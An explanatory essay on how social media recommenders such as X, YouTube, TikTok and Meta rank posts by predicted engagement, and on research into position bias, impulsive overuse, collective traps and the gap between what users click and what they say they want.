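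In August X added the weights. Keith Coleman, its head of product, told TechCrunch that outsiders could run some of the ranking code, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Commenters on Slashdot objected that nobody outside the company could confirm that the live site used the published version. The objection is fair and applies to all the figures that follow.

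*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk through the August code, counts about sixty predictions for every post. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by a user who reads each release with the help of an AI model, gives the values for early December. Some of them were:

| Predicted action | Weight in August 2026 | Weight in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Liking the post | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Replying to an original post by a mutual follow | 20 | 20 |
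| Copying the link | 20 | 20 |
| Pressing "not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Reporting the post | −234 | −234 |

*A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the report weight of 234 multiplies the chance that one particular viewer will report the post, and that the formula never counts the reports a post has received. Some users were therefore wrong to divide 234 by the like weight of 0.5 and conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. Rare actions need large weights to have any influence. With August's weight of 5 for an ordinary reply, the parking complaint would score 0.17 and still beat the photo's 0.10. But if the model also predicted a one-in-a-thousand chance of a report, that would subtract 0.234 and leave the complaint below zero. X's code squeezes negative scores into a narrow band below all the others, so the complaint would drop to the bottom.

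The penalty for "not interested" rose four times between August and December. By Mick's figures, the first two increases were exactly 10% each and the last was almost exactly 5%. These round numbers look more like trial-and-error adjustments than estimates of how much people mind a bad post. X also raised the weight of a like, so the penalty fell from the equivalent of about 86 likes to 79, although Mick says that the button now "costs more". The penalty did grow relative to copied links.

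A description of a feed can differ greatly from how the feed ranks posts, as a change X made in July shows. X began to favour posts from mutual follows, or people who follow each other. Hutchinson (2026), in *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals*, wrote that the change would help users see more from accounts they follow, but thought it shouldn't have been needed. In the code, the change adds 15 points to the weight for a reply, and only on original posts. The boost is therefore large for friends whose posts a user always replies to, and almost nothing for friends whose posts she always reads without replying.

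Several rules then alter the score:

- A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and a third 43.75%, down to a minimum of 25%.
- Posts from strangers keep 75%, as do replies and reposts from accounts the user follows.
- One post by a little-known author may get a lift to around the 15th place, so that the system can find out how people respond to it.
- A final step spreads out posts that resemble each other.

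After all this, the software that inserts advertisements can move ordinary posts again so that ads appear only beside content that advertisers find acceptable. These rules are also part of the encoded objective, though the ad-placement rule uses no prediction about the reader's interests.

X also uses language models to read posts. Because replies earn so many points, people write posts designed to attract them. Grok labels such posts, and according to X's description of the label, "predicted replies are not counted" when X ranks them. Mick couldn't find the final switch for this rule in the public code, so couldn't confirm that it was in force.

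Meta, YouTube and TikTok explain how their recommenders work but don't publish the weights. In January 2026 Meta's engineers described a model for Facebook Reels that learns from a survey asking people how well a video matches their interests. It predicts how everyone else would answer, and the ranking system uses those predictions alongside likes and watch time. The engineers reported that the model improved satisfaction, engagement and retention. In April 2025 Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, told investors that the first use of the company's language model, Llama, in Threads recommendations had also served an old objective, increasing time spent by 4%.

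YouTube has used surveys for longer. Goodrow explained in his 2021 post that the company asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts only time spent on videos with four or five as "valued watchtime". Few people answer, so a model estimates the missing ratings. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google adapted its Gemini language models for YouTube. Each video gets a short code, and the model learns to write the code of a video the person is likely to watch next, much as a chatbot writes the next word. This changes how YouTube finds videos, but someone still has to decide which viewing counts as a success.

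TikTok says its recommender uses a user's interactions, information about the video and details such as language and location, and gives time spent watching more weight than most other factors. In January 2026 a new joint venture took over TikTok in the United States and said it would retrain the recommender on American users' data. The Knight First Amendment Institute's analysis of Twitter argues that two different algorithms trained on the same data usually behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two sets of data. The American feed could therefore diverge from feeds in other countries without any change to the formula.

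### Why companies use engagement

Engagement data is much more plentiful than survey data. Someone who scrolls past 200 posts in an evening leaves a record of how long she looked at each one, but she may not answer a survey all year. Training a model with millions of parameters requires many examples, so Meta and YouTube use their few survey answers to predict the missing ones.

Time has another advantage over likes and replies, since it covers people who never press anything. X gave it little weight in August, only 0.004 per second, so two minutes of reading counted for slightly less than a like predicted with certainty. In October Elon Musk said X was developing models to better predict viewing time and completed reading, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). Such a system would give more weight to the friend who reads in silence,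 and also to a long post that people finish out of annoyance.

Engagement is also quick to measure. A two-week test can detect a small change in minutes watched. After a year, people might be able to say whether they have come to regret their viewing habits, but by then the company has changed the feed hundreds of times and can't tell which change was responsible.

Longer visits also bring in more advertising revenue, so a manager can estimate how much money a 1% gain in time spent is worth, but can't do the same for a 1% gain in users' satisfaction with that time. The proxies vary with the business. Music services also try to reduce cancelled subscriptions, and an ad auction multiplies the predicted response by the advertiser's bid.

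Engineers can build recommenders this way without contempt for users. A video that people abandon after five seconds is probably worse than one they finish, and engineers who see this evidence every day would be foolish to ignore it.

### What a click says about position

People can click only on what they notice, and they notice what is near the top. Reddit's r/popular feed is useful for studying this because it shows everyone the same posts in the same order. Chan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media*, recorded its top 100 posts every two minutes for 11 months. A post with twice as many comments as another had about 92% higher odds of still being in the top 50 at the next recording, and posts near the top also drew comments faster. Popularity seemed to raise a post's position, and a higher position may have made the post more popular, but recordings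 alone can't show by how much.

*The Ranking Effect* (Chan, Saha and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a post's position affects how likely people are to choose it. Each of 585 American Reddit users saw three screenshots of the feed, with ten posts in each, and picked one to three posts from each screenshot that they would like to read more about. The researchers rotated the posts while keeping them in the same sequence, so that the post at the top for one person was fourth or ninth for another.

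The odds that someone picked a post were about 40% lower when it was in positions six to ten than when the same post was at the top. Over the whole experiment, participants picked from the top position 628 times and from the tenth 426 times. Hiding the numbers of upvotes and comments made no clear difference, so people weren't simply picking the posts that were popular with others.

Hardly any participants were aware that a post's position had affected their choice. When asked how they had chosen, 94% mentioned the content of the posts and 4.6% mentioned position. They also did not rate a post as more relevant, trustworthy or well made when it appeared higher up.

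It is worth comparing this with an effect of taste. Before the experiment participants had ticked the topics that interested them, and a post on one of those topics had 40% higher odds of selection. A move from the lower half of the screen to the top raised the odds by roughly two thirds. A recommender that took these clicks as pure evidence of taste would be picking up its own ordering at least as strongly as the interests people had declared. (Posts from a community that someone regularly visited did better still, with odds more than doubled.)

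The setting was artificial, since participants had two minutes, a still picture and an instruction to choose something. On a phone, many people would never reach the tenth post, so the effect could easily be larger in daily use.

Engineers often describe the problem by splitting a click in two:

chance of a click = chance of noticing the item in that position × chance of choosing it once noticed

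If 90% of people notice the first item in a list and 10% of those choose it, 9% click. If 40% notice the tenth item and 20% of those choose it, 8% click. The first item gets more clicks, although the tenth would get twice as many as the first if people noticed both equally often. A system that retrains on these clicks will keep the first item on top, where it will collect more.

YouTube's engineers have tried to correct for the effect of position. Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2019), in *Recommending What Video to Watch Next*, added a small side model that estimates how much a video's position contributed to past clicks, then left position out when scoring new candidates. Chan and colleagues suggest occasionally shuffling the top posts so that each sometimes appears in a better position, though they concede that companies may not want a less predictable feed. Both methods correct only for position,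 so the data still include engagement prompted by a shocked face on a thumbnail or a video that starts automatically, which is weak evidence of what the viewer wanted.

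## Why do people keep consuming things they do not want?

Correcting clicks for position doesn't show whether people were glad they clicked. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, illustrate the problem with a party guest who empties a bowl of crisps. The host has to decide whether to refill it. The guest may love crisps, or she may be hoping that someone will move the bowl out of her reach. Refilling it because she ate so many may make her evening worse, even if the host means well. If she had emptied a bowl of salad, he could safely assume she wanted more.

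In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the company wants only to make its users as well off as possible. But it can't observe how well off they are, so it infers this from their behaviour (their "revealed preference") and treats a longer visit as the sign of a happier user. Kleinberg and colleagues leave out profit to see how much goes wrong without it, and they don't claim that real companies are this benevolent. Volunteers who wrote a browser plug-in to re-rank someone's feed would have the same problem if they could observe only that person's behaviour.

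### Two selves and a feed

The model divides a user in two. An impulsive self reacts to whatever is on the screen, while a considered self thinks ahead and decides whether to open the app at all. Four numbers describe a visit:

- p is the probability, after each item, that the impulsive self goes straight on to the next one. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".
- q is the probability, after each item, that the considered self is still interested.
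- v is the average value of an item to the considered self while that interest lasts.
- W is what the user gives up by staying for one more item, such as sleep or a conversation.

Suppose she opens the app and watches a first item. She still wants a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on, so the expected number of items she wants is 1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1−q). She gains v and loses W from each. The impulsive self makes no difference during this stretch, because both selves want to continue.

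At some point she has had enough, but she can leave only when the impulsive self lets go. With probability p the last item pulls her into one more, with probability p² into two more, and so on, which adds p/(1−p) unwanted items on average. The considered self gets nothing from these and still pays W for each. Putting the two stretches together gives:

expected session length = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

expected utility = (v−W)/(1−q) − pW/(1−p)

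A user's considered self has a fair idea of what a visit to the app will be worth, so she doesn't open it if she expects the visit to leave her worse off.

Now let v be 3 and W be 1, and compare four feeds:

| Feed | p | q | Items per session | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pull on the impulsive self | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 10 |
| Strong pull | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| The strongest pull she will put up with | 10/11 | 0.8 | 15 | 0 |
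| No pull, but more that interests her | 0 | 13/14 | 14 | 28 |

With no pull, she watches five items and gains 2 points from each, for a total of 10. Then the company finds that clips with a cliffhanger keep people watching, and p rises to 0.9. She now watches nine more items that she didn't want, which reduces her total to 1. At p = 10/11 the visit is worth nothing to her, and if the company raises p any further, she stops coming.

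In the company's records, her sessions grow from 5 items to 14 and then 15, and then suddenly stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call this going "cold turkey", and say that people who announce they are deleting an account are often among the platform's heaviest users. They also prove that if a company can vary only moreishness, the setting that produces the longest sessions always leaves the user with a utility of exactly zero.

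The last feed in the table also produces sessions of 14 items, because the company found more items she really wanted to see. A team that sees the average session grow from 5 items to 14 can't tell from that number whether she has gained 18 points or lost 9. A larger test wouldn't help, since it would only measure the average more precisely.

### When a long session is a good sign

Moreishness isn't always bad. The qualities that make a documentary hard to switch off may also make it worth watching. Suppose each item's value rises with its pull, so that v is 3 + p, and leave q and W as they were. Her utility then climbs from 10 to a peak of about 11.5, when p is near 0.55 and she watches about six items. Beyond that, extra pull does more harm than good. A company that maximises session length would keep increasing the pull until she watched almost 20 items and got nothing out of them.

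Engagement can also mislead when no impulse is involved. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. If each instalment is worth 1.2 and q is 0.95, a viewer with perfect self-control will watch 20 instalments and gain 4 points in all. She would have gained 10 from the five better items in the first row of the table, but the company would choose the series because she watches more items.

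They prove that the longest sessions can fail to be the best ones for only two reasons. Either the content is more moreish, or it holds people's interest for longer while giving them less per item. Maximising engagement therefore works well enough when nothing on offer is very moreish and everything is of roughly equal value. A library of recipes might come close to meeting those conditions, but a feed that mixes recipes with celebrity gossip would not.

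The thumbnails on a page of recommendations can themselves set off an impulse. If each of five thumbnails independently has a 20% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 67%. A longer list gives users better options but makes them less likely to choose with deliberation. Optimising for engagement will usually favour a longer list than the user would, though Kleinberg and colleagues construct a case where it favours a shorter one.

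A company would need evidence from outside the session to tell which kind of feed it has. It could ask people how much of their time they regretted. It could check whether fewer people open the app when sessions are longer, which would suggest that some have started to stay away. It could also interrupt the feed with a suggested break. People who still want to watch will carry on after the break, so if many leave right away, they were probably watching on impulse.

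What a user gives up for a session also depends on when it happens. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026), a study of how to predict which social media sessions people will regret, argues that a session is a problem when it conflicts with something more important, however long it lasts. It cites a finding by Reinecke and Hofmann that more than half of social media sessions conflict with other important goals. The formula shows why length is a poor guide. If p is 0.5, the student with the football clips watches six on average. Those six clips are worth 9 points to him on a free afternoon, when W is 1, but nothing the night before an exam, when W might be 2.5.

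The model optimistically assumes that the considered self correctly predicts what a visit will be worth, so nobody in the model keeps opening an app that leaves them worse off on average. A real person who expects to stay for five minutes and stays for fifty could keep opening such an app. The model also leaves out habit, although yesterday's scrolling may well make today's harder to resist.

### Do recommenders learn impulses first?

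Kleinberg and colleagues show that a company can mistake impulse for preference. In *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, Lerman (2026) argues that recommenders are biased towards that mistake. She uses "functional misalignment" to mean a structural mismatch between the behaviour that algorithms optimise and what people want, need or value. She calls it functional because the software works exactly as its designers intended.

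Lerman argues that impulsive reactions are easier to predict than considered judgements because they are quick, frequent and similar from person to person. A system trained to predict behaviour will therefore mostly learn impulses. She adds that the feedback loop between recommendations and training data then strengthens this bias, and that across millions of users, the material that provokes the most reliable reactions spreads furthest. She partly attributes political hostility and distress among teenagers to this.

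She presents a framework and no new data, so its parts rest on quite different support:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| People under a heavier mental load rely more on shortcuts, and so become more predictable | Measured, on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange |
| Ranking by popularity magnifies small early leads | Measured, in the MusicLab experiment |
| Recommenders therefore favour impulsive reactions over considered ones | Argued |
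| Polarisation and distress among teenagers share this cause | Argued |

In MusicLab, which Salganik, Dodds and Watts published in 2006, people rated and downloaded songs by unknown artists from a list ordered by earlier downloads. A few songs came to dominate, and different songs did so in groups that had started out identical. Ratings from people who couldn't see a song's popularity predicted its success poorly. This is sound evidence for the loop, but everyone in a group saw the same list, and the experiment didn't compare impulses with considered wishes. An audit of Twitter, described in the next section, comes closer to making that comparison. On mental health, Lerman herself notes that researchers still dispute whether social media causes the harm.

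The third claim in the table is plausible, but it doesn't follow from predictability alone. Someone who plays the same news bulletin at seven every morning is extremely predictable, but may fully endorse the habit. Recommenders also don't promote everything they can predict. X, for instance, lowers a post's score when it predicts that a user will report it. Recommenders lean towards impulse because companies mostly record and reward what people do within a few seconds of seeing a post.

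Lerman's claim that more data and better models won't close the gap is better supported. The student with the football clips is an example.

A recent field experiment recorded a feedback loop as it happened. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a large short-video platform's attempt to reduce late-night use. The platform had celebrities record short videos telling people to go to bed, and between 1 and 5 a.m. it raised the ranking scores of these videos for a randomly chosen group of users. During the campaign week, the group's late-night use rose by 14.75% compared with the other users', and their overall use rose by 2.18%. Their use stayed higher for several weeks after the platform removed the boost.

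Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been underestimating how much some users liked celebrity videos because it had shown them so few. The campaign supplied the missing evidence, and the system then recommended more of these videos. The researchers regard this as an improvement in matching because it corrected a mistaken estimate of users' tastes.

The platform recorded viewing, which doesn't show whether people wanted to keep watching. A woman who discovered a singer she loves and a man who stayed up watching when he wanted to be asleep by two would both count as successes for the new recommendations. The claim about users' tastes may well be right, but viewing data alone can't confirm it.

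### How much use is unwanted?

Measuring how much of their use people would rather avoid requires giving them a way to reduce it. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports an experiment that did this with about 2,000 American adults, recruited through Facebook and Instagram advertisements in 2020. Each participant installed the app Phone Dashboard, which recorded time spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The economists then randomly assigned two treatments.

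One treatment tested whether people used the apps partly out of habit. For three weeks, people in this group earned $2.50 for every hour by which they cut their use. They cut it by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. After the payments ended, they still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the control group over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less over the three weeks after that, because using less for a while had made it easier to continue.

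The other treatment tested self-control by letting people set a daily limit for each app. The limit took effect the next day, and most people could not override it immediately. Someone who always does what she planned has no use for such a limit. Nobody paid the participants to set limits, but 78% set ones that constrained their use and kept them into the final weeks. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over the 12 weeks. On average, they were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks.

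From these results, Allcott and colleagues estimated that self-control problems account for 31% of the time people spent on the six apps, or 48 minutes a day. This is more than 22 minutes because of habit. Unintended use today makes people want to use the apps more tomorrow, so permanently removing self-control problems would save more time than can be observed in a 12-week experiment. The 16% was measured directly, but the 31% also depends on assumptions about how habits fade and how demand responds to price. Most of the alternative assumptions they tried gave a figure higher than 31%.

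The control group also underestimated how much they would use the apps over the following three weeks. The error was only 6.1 minutes a day, about 4%, but they underestimated their use in every survey, even though the researchers had just reminded them of their recent use. So real users lack some, but not much, of the foresight that Kleinberg and colleagues give the considered self.

People varied widely around the average of 48 minutes. In *Digital addiction* (2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song put the figure below 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and above 100 minutes for 13%. At the outset, about 42% said they didn't want to change the time they spent on their phones, and about 40% said they wanted to cut it by more than a fifth.

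The participants weren't a representative sample, and weighting the results to resemble the national population raised the estimate. The surveys guided participants through setting limits, which probably made the limits more effective than if people had to find them in a settings menu. The experiment took place at the start of the pandemic, before short videos had spread to most of these apps.

A more basic limitation is that the 31% figure doesn't show how much algorithmic ranking contributes to overuse. It measures overuse from every source, including web browsers, which were among the six apps, and messages from friends that no algorithm has ranked.

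Two other studies look more directly at the design of the feed. *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022) describes an experiment on Douyin in which researchers gave people an incentive either to switch off personalised recommendations for four weeks or to stop using the app altogether. Those who switched off personalisation used Douyin significantly less afterwards than a control group, and said they worked or studied more efficiently. Those who stopped using the app went back to their old level of use, and their mental health was worse.

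The result fits the idea that personalisation feeds a habit. Another explanation is that four weeks of badly chosen videos might put anyone off an app, and the first group did end up with a lower opinion of Douyin.

Marginal Revolution's *Short Videos, Big Self-Control Problems* (2026) describes a study of video length by Renjie Bao of Princeton, who used data from an American app that shows dramas in one-minute episodes. Viewers buy credit from a menu on which the price is not proportional to the amount, so what they buy gives a clue to how much they plan to watch. Paying viewers watched 82.1% more than they had intended.

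Bao explains this by how long a temptation lasts, which he estimates at 11.2 minutes on average. A viewer who finishes a 45-minute episode decides whether to watch another after the urge that made her press play has passed. With one-minute episodes, she makes that decision about eleven times while the urge is still strong, and each new episode can renew it. Watching one more is also a smaller commitment when it takes only a minute. His simulations suggest that longer episodes, breaks and default limits would all leave viewers better off in the long run.

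This helps explain what p stands for in the crisps model. A company can raise p by cutting the same drama into smaller pieces, without finding more tempting material. The 82.1% figure applies to people who pay for serial melodrama on one app, so applying it to Instagram or YouTube would be a mistake.

### Staying because everyone else has stayed

Weak self-control is one reason people use something they would rather be without. Another is that being the only one not using it would be worse. Suppose a student rates a world without an app at 0, using the app at −1, and being the only one of her friends who isn't on it at −3. She will use the app every day, even if she has strong self-control.

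Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested for this among American college students in the summer of 2023. They asked students how much money they would need to deactivate an account for four weeks, using a procedure that gave them a reason to answer truthfully. A computer would draw a random offer, and a student whose stated price was below it could be chosen to deactivate and receive the full offer. A student who overstated her price would therefore only have risked losing a deal she wanted.

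The researchers asked the question under three conditions. In the third, one student would choose for every participant at her university, and the researchers would compensate the other participants.

| Condition | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| She leaves and the other students stay | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| She leaves after the other participants have had paid offers to leave too | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
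| All participants leave, including her | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

These figures are averages. Among active users, 60% on TikTok and 46% on Instagram would have paid to have everyone, including themselves, leave the platform. When the researchers asked why people still used a platform they wished didn't exist, the most common answer was fear of missing out. *Product market traps in social media* (2026), a later summary by the same team, reports that the average for TikTok rises to $43 when students who don't use it are included.

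Bursztyn and colleagues ran the same experiment on map apps to check whether students simply like the idea of everyone putting their phones away. Nobody feels left out for not using a map app, and the average student wanted to be paid to have everyone give up map apps.

The sample is a bigger worry, because only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part in a deactivation study, and people who love an app are presumably less willing to give it up. On a simpler hypothetical question, 57% of the Instagram users who agreed preferred a world without Instagram, compared with 39% of those who declined. The mass deactivation also depended on recruiting two thirds of a university's students, and participants in the Instagram study thought, on average, that there was a 45% chance it would happen. Those who thought it more likely were keener to see the platform go. The dollar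 figures are therefore rough and don't describe students in general, but a large minority seems to feel trapped even among those who declined to take part.

Revealed preference fails here in a different way than in the crisps model. The student's choice to open TikTok shows that she prefers using it to being left out, but the company has no data about a world in which neither she nor her friends use it. In the formula, her friends' use of TikTok has lowered W, the value of what she could do instead.

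Even if TikTok showed all students exactly the videos they would choose on reflection, some might still wish that the whole campus would quit. This collective trap is therefore better evidence of whether people are better off with a platform than of whether its ranking suits them. But the two problems can make each other worse. Allcott and colleagues point out that when one person's overuse draws in her friends, their habits grow too.

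### Should the considered self win?

People who tell a survey that they spend too long on Instagram may only be giving the respectable answer. The experiments were designed to account for this. Participants gave up money to keep their limits, and 24% said they valued the bonus for cutting back more highly because they wanted to give themselves an incentive.

People may even pay for a restriction to please the researcher or by mistake, as other economists have found with commitment contracts for exercise. Allcott and colleagues reply that their participants kept the limits in place for 12 weeks, and that those who used them most also reported more signs of addiction and a stronger wish to cut down. Their reply is convincing on whether the problem exists.

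The regret is real, but for the average user it is small compared with what she would lose by leaving while others stayed. A price of $4.20 for three weeks comes to 20 cents a day, and Allcott and colleagues estimate a similar loss from self-control problems, $4.62 per person over three weeks. That would be about $20 billion a year for all American users, but they also cite estimates that a single platform brings its users between $50 billion and over $300 billion in value. The students in Bursztyn's study wanted $55 to leave TikTok for four weeks, although part of that compensated them for the nuisance of proving they had left.

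A deeper objection is that, even if the two selves disagree, we need a reason to let the considered one prevail. Kleinberg and colleagues openly treat the long-run self's preferences as the person's "actual" preferences. No experiment could establish that, because it is an assumption built into the formula. In the worked example, the nine extra items lower the user's total by nine points because the fun of watching them is counted as zero. If we credited her with one point of enjoyment for each, the loss would disappear.

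People's considered wishes can be a bad guide to what a recommender should show them. Suppose a man plans on Sunday to watch documentaries all week, partly because he would like to be someone who watches them. By Wednesday he has had a wretched day at work and needs to laugh. He didn't allow for this when he made the plan, and a recommender that held him to it would serve him badly.

Still, there are reasons to give more weight to what people want on reflection than to their impulses when the subject is how long to stay. On reflection, people take the next morning into account. There is also some evidence that cutting down doesn't make people less happy, as it should if their wish to do so were merely puritanical. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, the group that was paid to use less scored slightly higher on overall wellbeing, by 0.09 standard deviations. Most of the gain came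 from better concentration and less distraction, with no clear change in happiness, anxiety or depression. Setting limits had a smaller effect on wellbeing, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero.

People can want less of something and still want some of it. The Douyin volunteers who stopped completely felt worse, and in the crisps model the considered self also wants the first five items.

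A remaining objection is that people value much of what holds their attention. Most participants in *Digital Addiction* thought their phones made their lives better, and 19% thought their phones made their lives worse. The 2026 brief suggests separating the features people value from those that only hold their attention by asking whether people would choose them in advance. A better search for old friends and a countdown to the next video might each add five minutes to a visit. People deciding the night before would probably keep the search, and many would turn off the countdown.

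The test has to allow for differences between people. Kleinberg and colleagues observe that some party guests can't stop eating nuts while others have no trouble stopping, and people in the phone experiment varied just as widely. If a company shortened everyone's sessions by 48 minutes, some people would get back less than half of the time they wished they hadn't spent, while others would lose time they had meant to enjoy.

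## Do social feeds show people what they say they want?

Phone limits show how much time people would like back, but not what they think of the posts they saw. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked Twitter users what they thought of individual tweets in their feeds.

In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users from an online panel. Each participant installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets of their ranked feed and covered the page while it worked so that they couldn't read the tweets early. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the participant followed. These formed a reverse-chronological feed, an alternative Twitter offered that doesn't use predictive ranking.

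Participants then rated the tweets from both feeds, mixed together in random order. They judged how angry, sad, anxious or happy each author seemed, and how the tweet made them feel. If they thought a tweet was political, they also said which way it leaned, whether it attacked the other side, and whether it made them feel better or worse about the left and the right. Finally, they were asked whether they wanted to see tweets like that one when they used Twitter, with the options yes, no or indifferent. Some people took part more than once, and the researchers collected 1,730 pairs of feeds in total.

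Someone who follows angry people will see angry posts however the software orders her feed. Comparing her ranked feed with a reverse-chronological one therefore shows what ranking adds to her own choice of whom to follow.

### What ranking added

Milli and colleagues report their results in standard deviations, which here measure how much people's feeds normally differ from one another. Participants scored each author's anger from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("extremely"), and the researchers averaged the scores for each person's reverse-chronological feed. The standard deviation of these averages was about 0.4 points. Ranking raised average anger by 0.19 points, or 0.47 standard deviations, which is roughly the effect of one tweet in a feed of ten going from not angry at all to somewhat angry.

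| Measure | Effect of ranking, in standard deviations | The same effect in plain units |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 | 0.19 points higher on the 0–4 scale |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 | 11.6% of tweets, up from 8.5% |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 | 0.11 points higher |
| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 | 0.09 points higher |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 | 65% wanted, up from 63% |
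| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 | 56% wanted, down from 60% |

The researchers had predicted that the ranked feed would leave readers happier and less angry, because companies test their algorithms partly by whether people come back, and pleasant feelings ought to make them return. Readers did feel slightly happier, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious.

The extra hostility is less surprising. An earlier study, *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021), found that people on Facebook and Twitter were substantially more likely to share posts about political opponents. This effect was much stronger than that of emotional language. A formula that rewards predicted reposts and replies will tend to rank such posts higher, even if nobody at the company wants more hostility.

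### A near tie overall, and a loss on politics

Overall, participants wanted a slightly larger share of the tweets in the ranked feed, and the share they explicitly did not want was 13% in both feeds. These results count against the idea that ranking fills feeds with things people don't want.

Still, the advantage is tiny, equivalent to one answer in about 43 changing from "indifferent" to "yes". Twitter's internal experiments, which Milli and colleagues cite, had shown that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed. So the ranked feed's advantage over a list of the newest tweets is clearer in what people do than in what they say they want.

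On politics the ranked feed did worse than the list. Participants did not want 22% of its political tweets, compared with 16% in the reverse-chronological feed. The two feeds contained about the same amount of politics, so the ranked feed must have gained on everything else. Engagement may be a tolerable proxy when people are choosing among jokes, sport and animals, and a worse one when they reply to a tweet because it annoyed them. A company that looked only at the overall average would see a small success and miss this. (The loss shouldn't be exaggerated either, since people wanted more than half of the political tweets that the algorithm chose.)

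Participants may have disliked these tweets because they were hostile, or because they came from the other side. For left-leaning participants, 8% of political tweets leaned right in the reverse-chronological feed, compared with 16% in the ranked one. For right-leaning participants, 21% of political tweets leaned left in both feeds. Twitter's algorithm therefore did not stop people from seeing tweets from the other side, and some users may have liked it less for that reason.

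### A feed made from people's own answers

Milli and colleagues also used the ratings to build a third feed. They gave each tweet 1 point for a "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for a "no". They then kept each person's ten highest-scoring tweets and broke ties at random.

On average, the two ten-tweet feeds had 2.35 tweets in common, so each participant had about 18 different tweets to rate. Participants wanted nearly two thirds of them, or about 11 tweets for ten places. For typical participants, the new ranking therefore mostly removed the tweets they didn't want and chose among the rest at random.

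A feed made from tweets that readers say they want will naturally score well on that measure, but this one also differed from Twitter's ranked feed in other ways. It contained less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile, but almost all of this improvement came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents were about as common in both feeds. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between the two feeds.

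Suppose a left-leaning woman is asked whether she wants to see each of three political tweets: one that insults Democrats, one that insults Republicans, and one that politely argues for lower taxes. If she says yes only to the insult aimed at Republicans, a feed based on her answers will be calmer for her and more one-sided.

The feed has improved according to her stated preference. She might want to hear from a civil conservative now and then if she thought about it more, but she had little time to reflect while answering several questions about each of about twenty tweets in half an hour.

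Feeds based on what people say they want may also have been one-sided because there were few civil tweets from the other side to choose from. Milli and colleagues had only about twenty tweets per person, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm, while Twitter has far more. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, hostility fell sharply and people did not see more of their own side. So asking people what they want doesn't inevitably make their feeds one-sided.

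### How far the audit reaches

The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall. Of the participants, 53% were under 35 and 56% were Democrats, compared with 33% and 43% of Twitter users in a 2020 national election survey. All participants had also agreed to install a researcher's software.

Elon Musk's tweets appeared 1,387 times in participants' ranked feeds and 151 times in their reverse-chronological ones, a gain of 1,236. The next most amplified account gained 144. During the study, the newsletter Platformer reported that Twitter had added code to boost its owner's tweets, which Musk denied. If Platformer was right, some of the difference between the feeds reflects a decision by the owner rather than predictions of engagement.

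The reverse-chronological feed also has a bias, towards accounts that post all day. Reuters appeared 532 times in the chronological feed and 14 times in the ranked one. Few people who follow a news agency want every headline, so a ranked feed should be able to beat this baseline easily.

X has since replaced the prediction model that Milli and colleagues audited, so their figures describe Twitter in early 2023. The 0.47 can't be assumed to hold for X today, still less for TikTok. The audit is more useful as evidence that a widely used feed can increase time spent while giving people almost no more of what they say they want.

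### What people would show to everyone

Participants in the audit judged tweets for themselves, and people may answer differently when asked what a platform should show to everybody. In *People Think That Social Media Platforms Do (but Should Not) Amplify Divisive Content*, Rathje, Robertson and colleagues (2024) asked that question of 511 Americans, chosen to match the population by age, gender and ethnicity.

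Respondents thought that divisive posts, moral outrage and misinformation were likely to go viral but shouldn't. They thought accurate, nuanced and educational posts should go viral but were unlikely to. Most respondents shared these views, which varied little with their politics or how much they used social media.

This broad agreement is better evidence of what people think would be good for the public than of what they want to read themselves. It is easy to tell a survey that you favour nuance. People can also hold that view sincerely and still enjoy arguments in their own feeds, just as someone can support a tax on sugar and buy fizzy drinks.

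Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, had young Americans assemble a feed. They began with a survey in which participants had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight Facebook posts and react to whatever caught their attention. Participants then saw eight different posts of the same types and divided ten coins among them according to how much they wanted such posts in their ideal feed. Participants gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources, as judged mainly by a service that rates news outlets, but had not reacted to those sources any more often.

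This is the familiar gap between what people do and what they say, though the method may have widened it. The researchers put a timer on the screen and told participants to react instinctively, which probably made them act more like the impulsive self in the crisps model than they would when using a feed normally.

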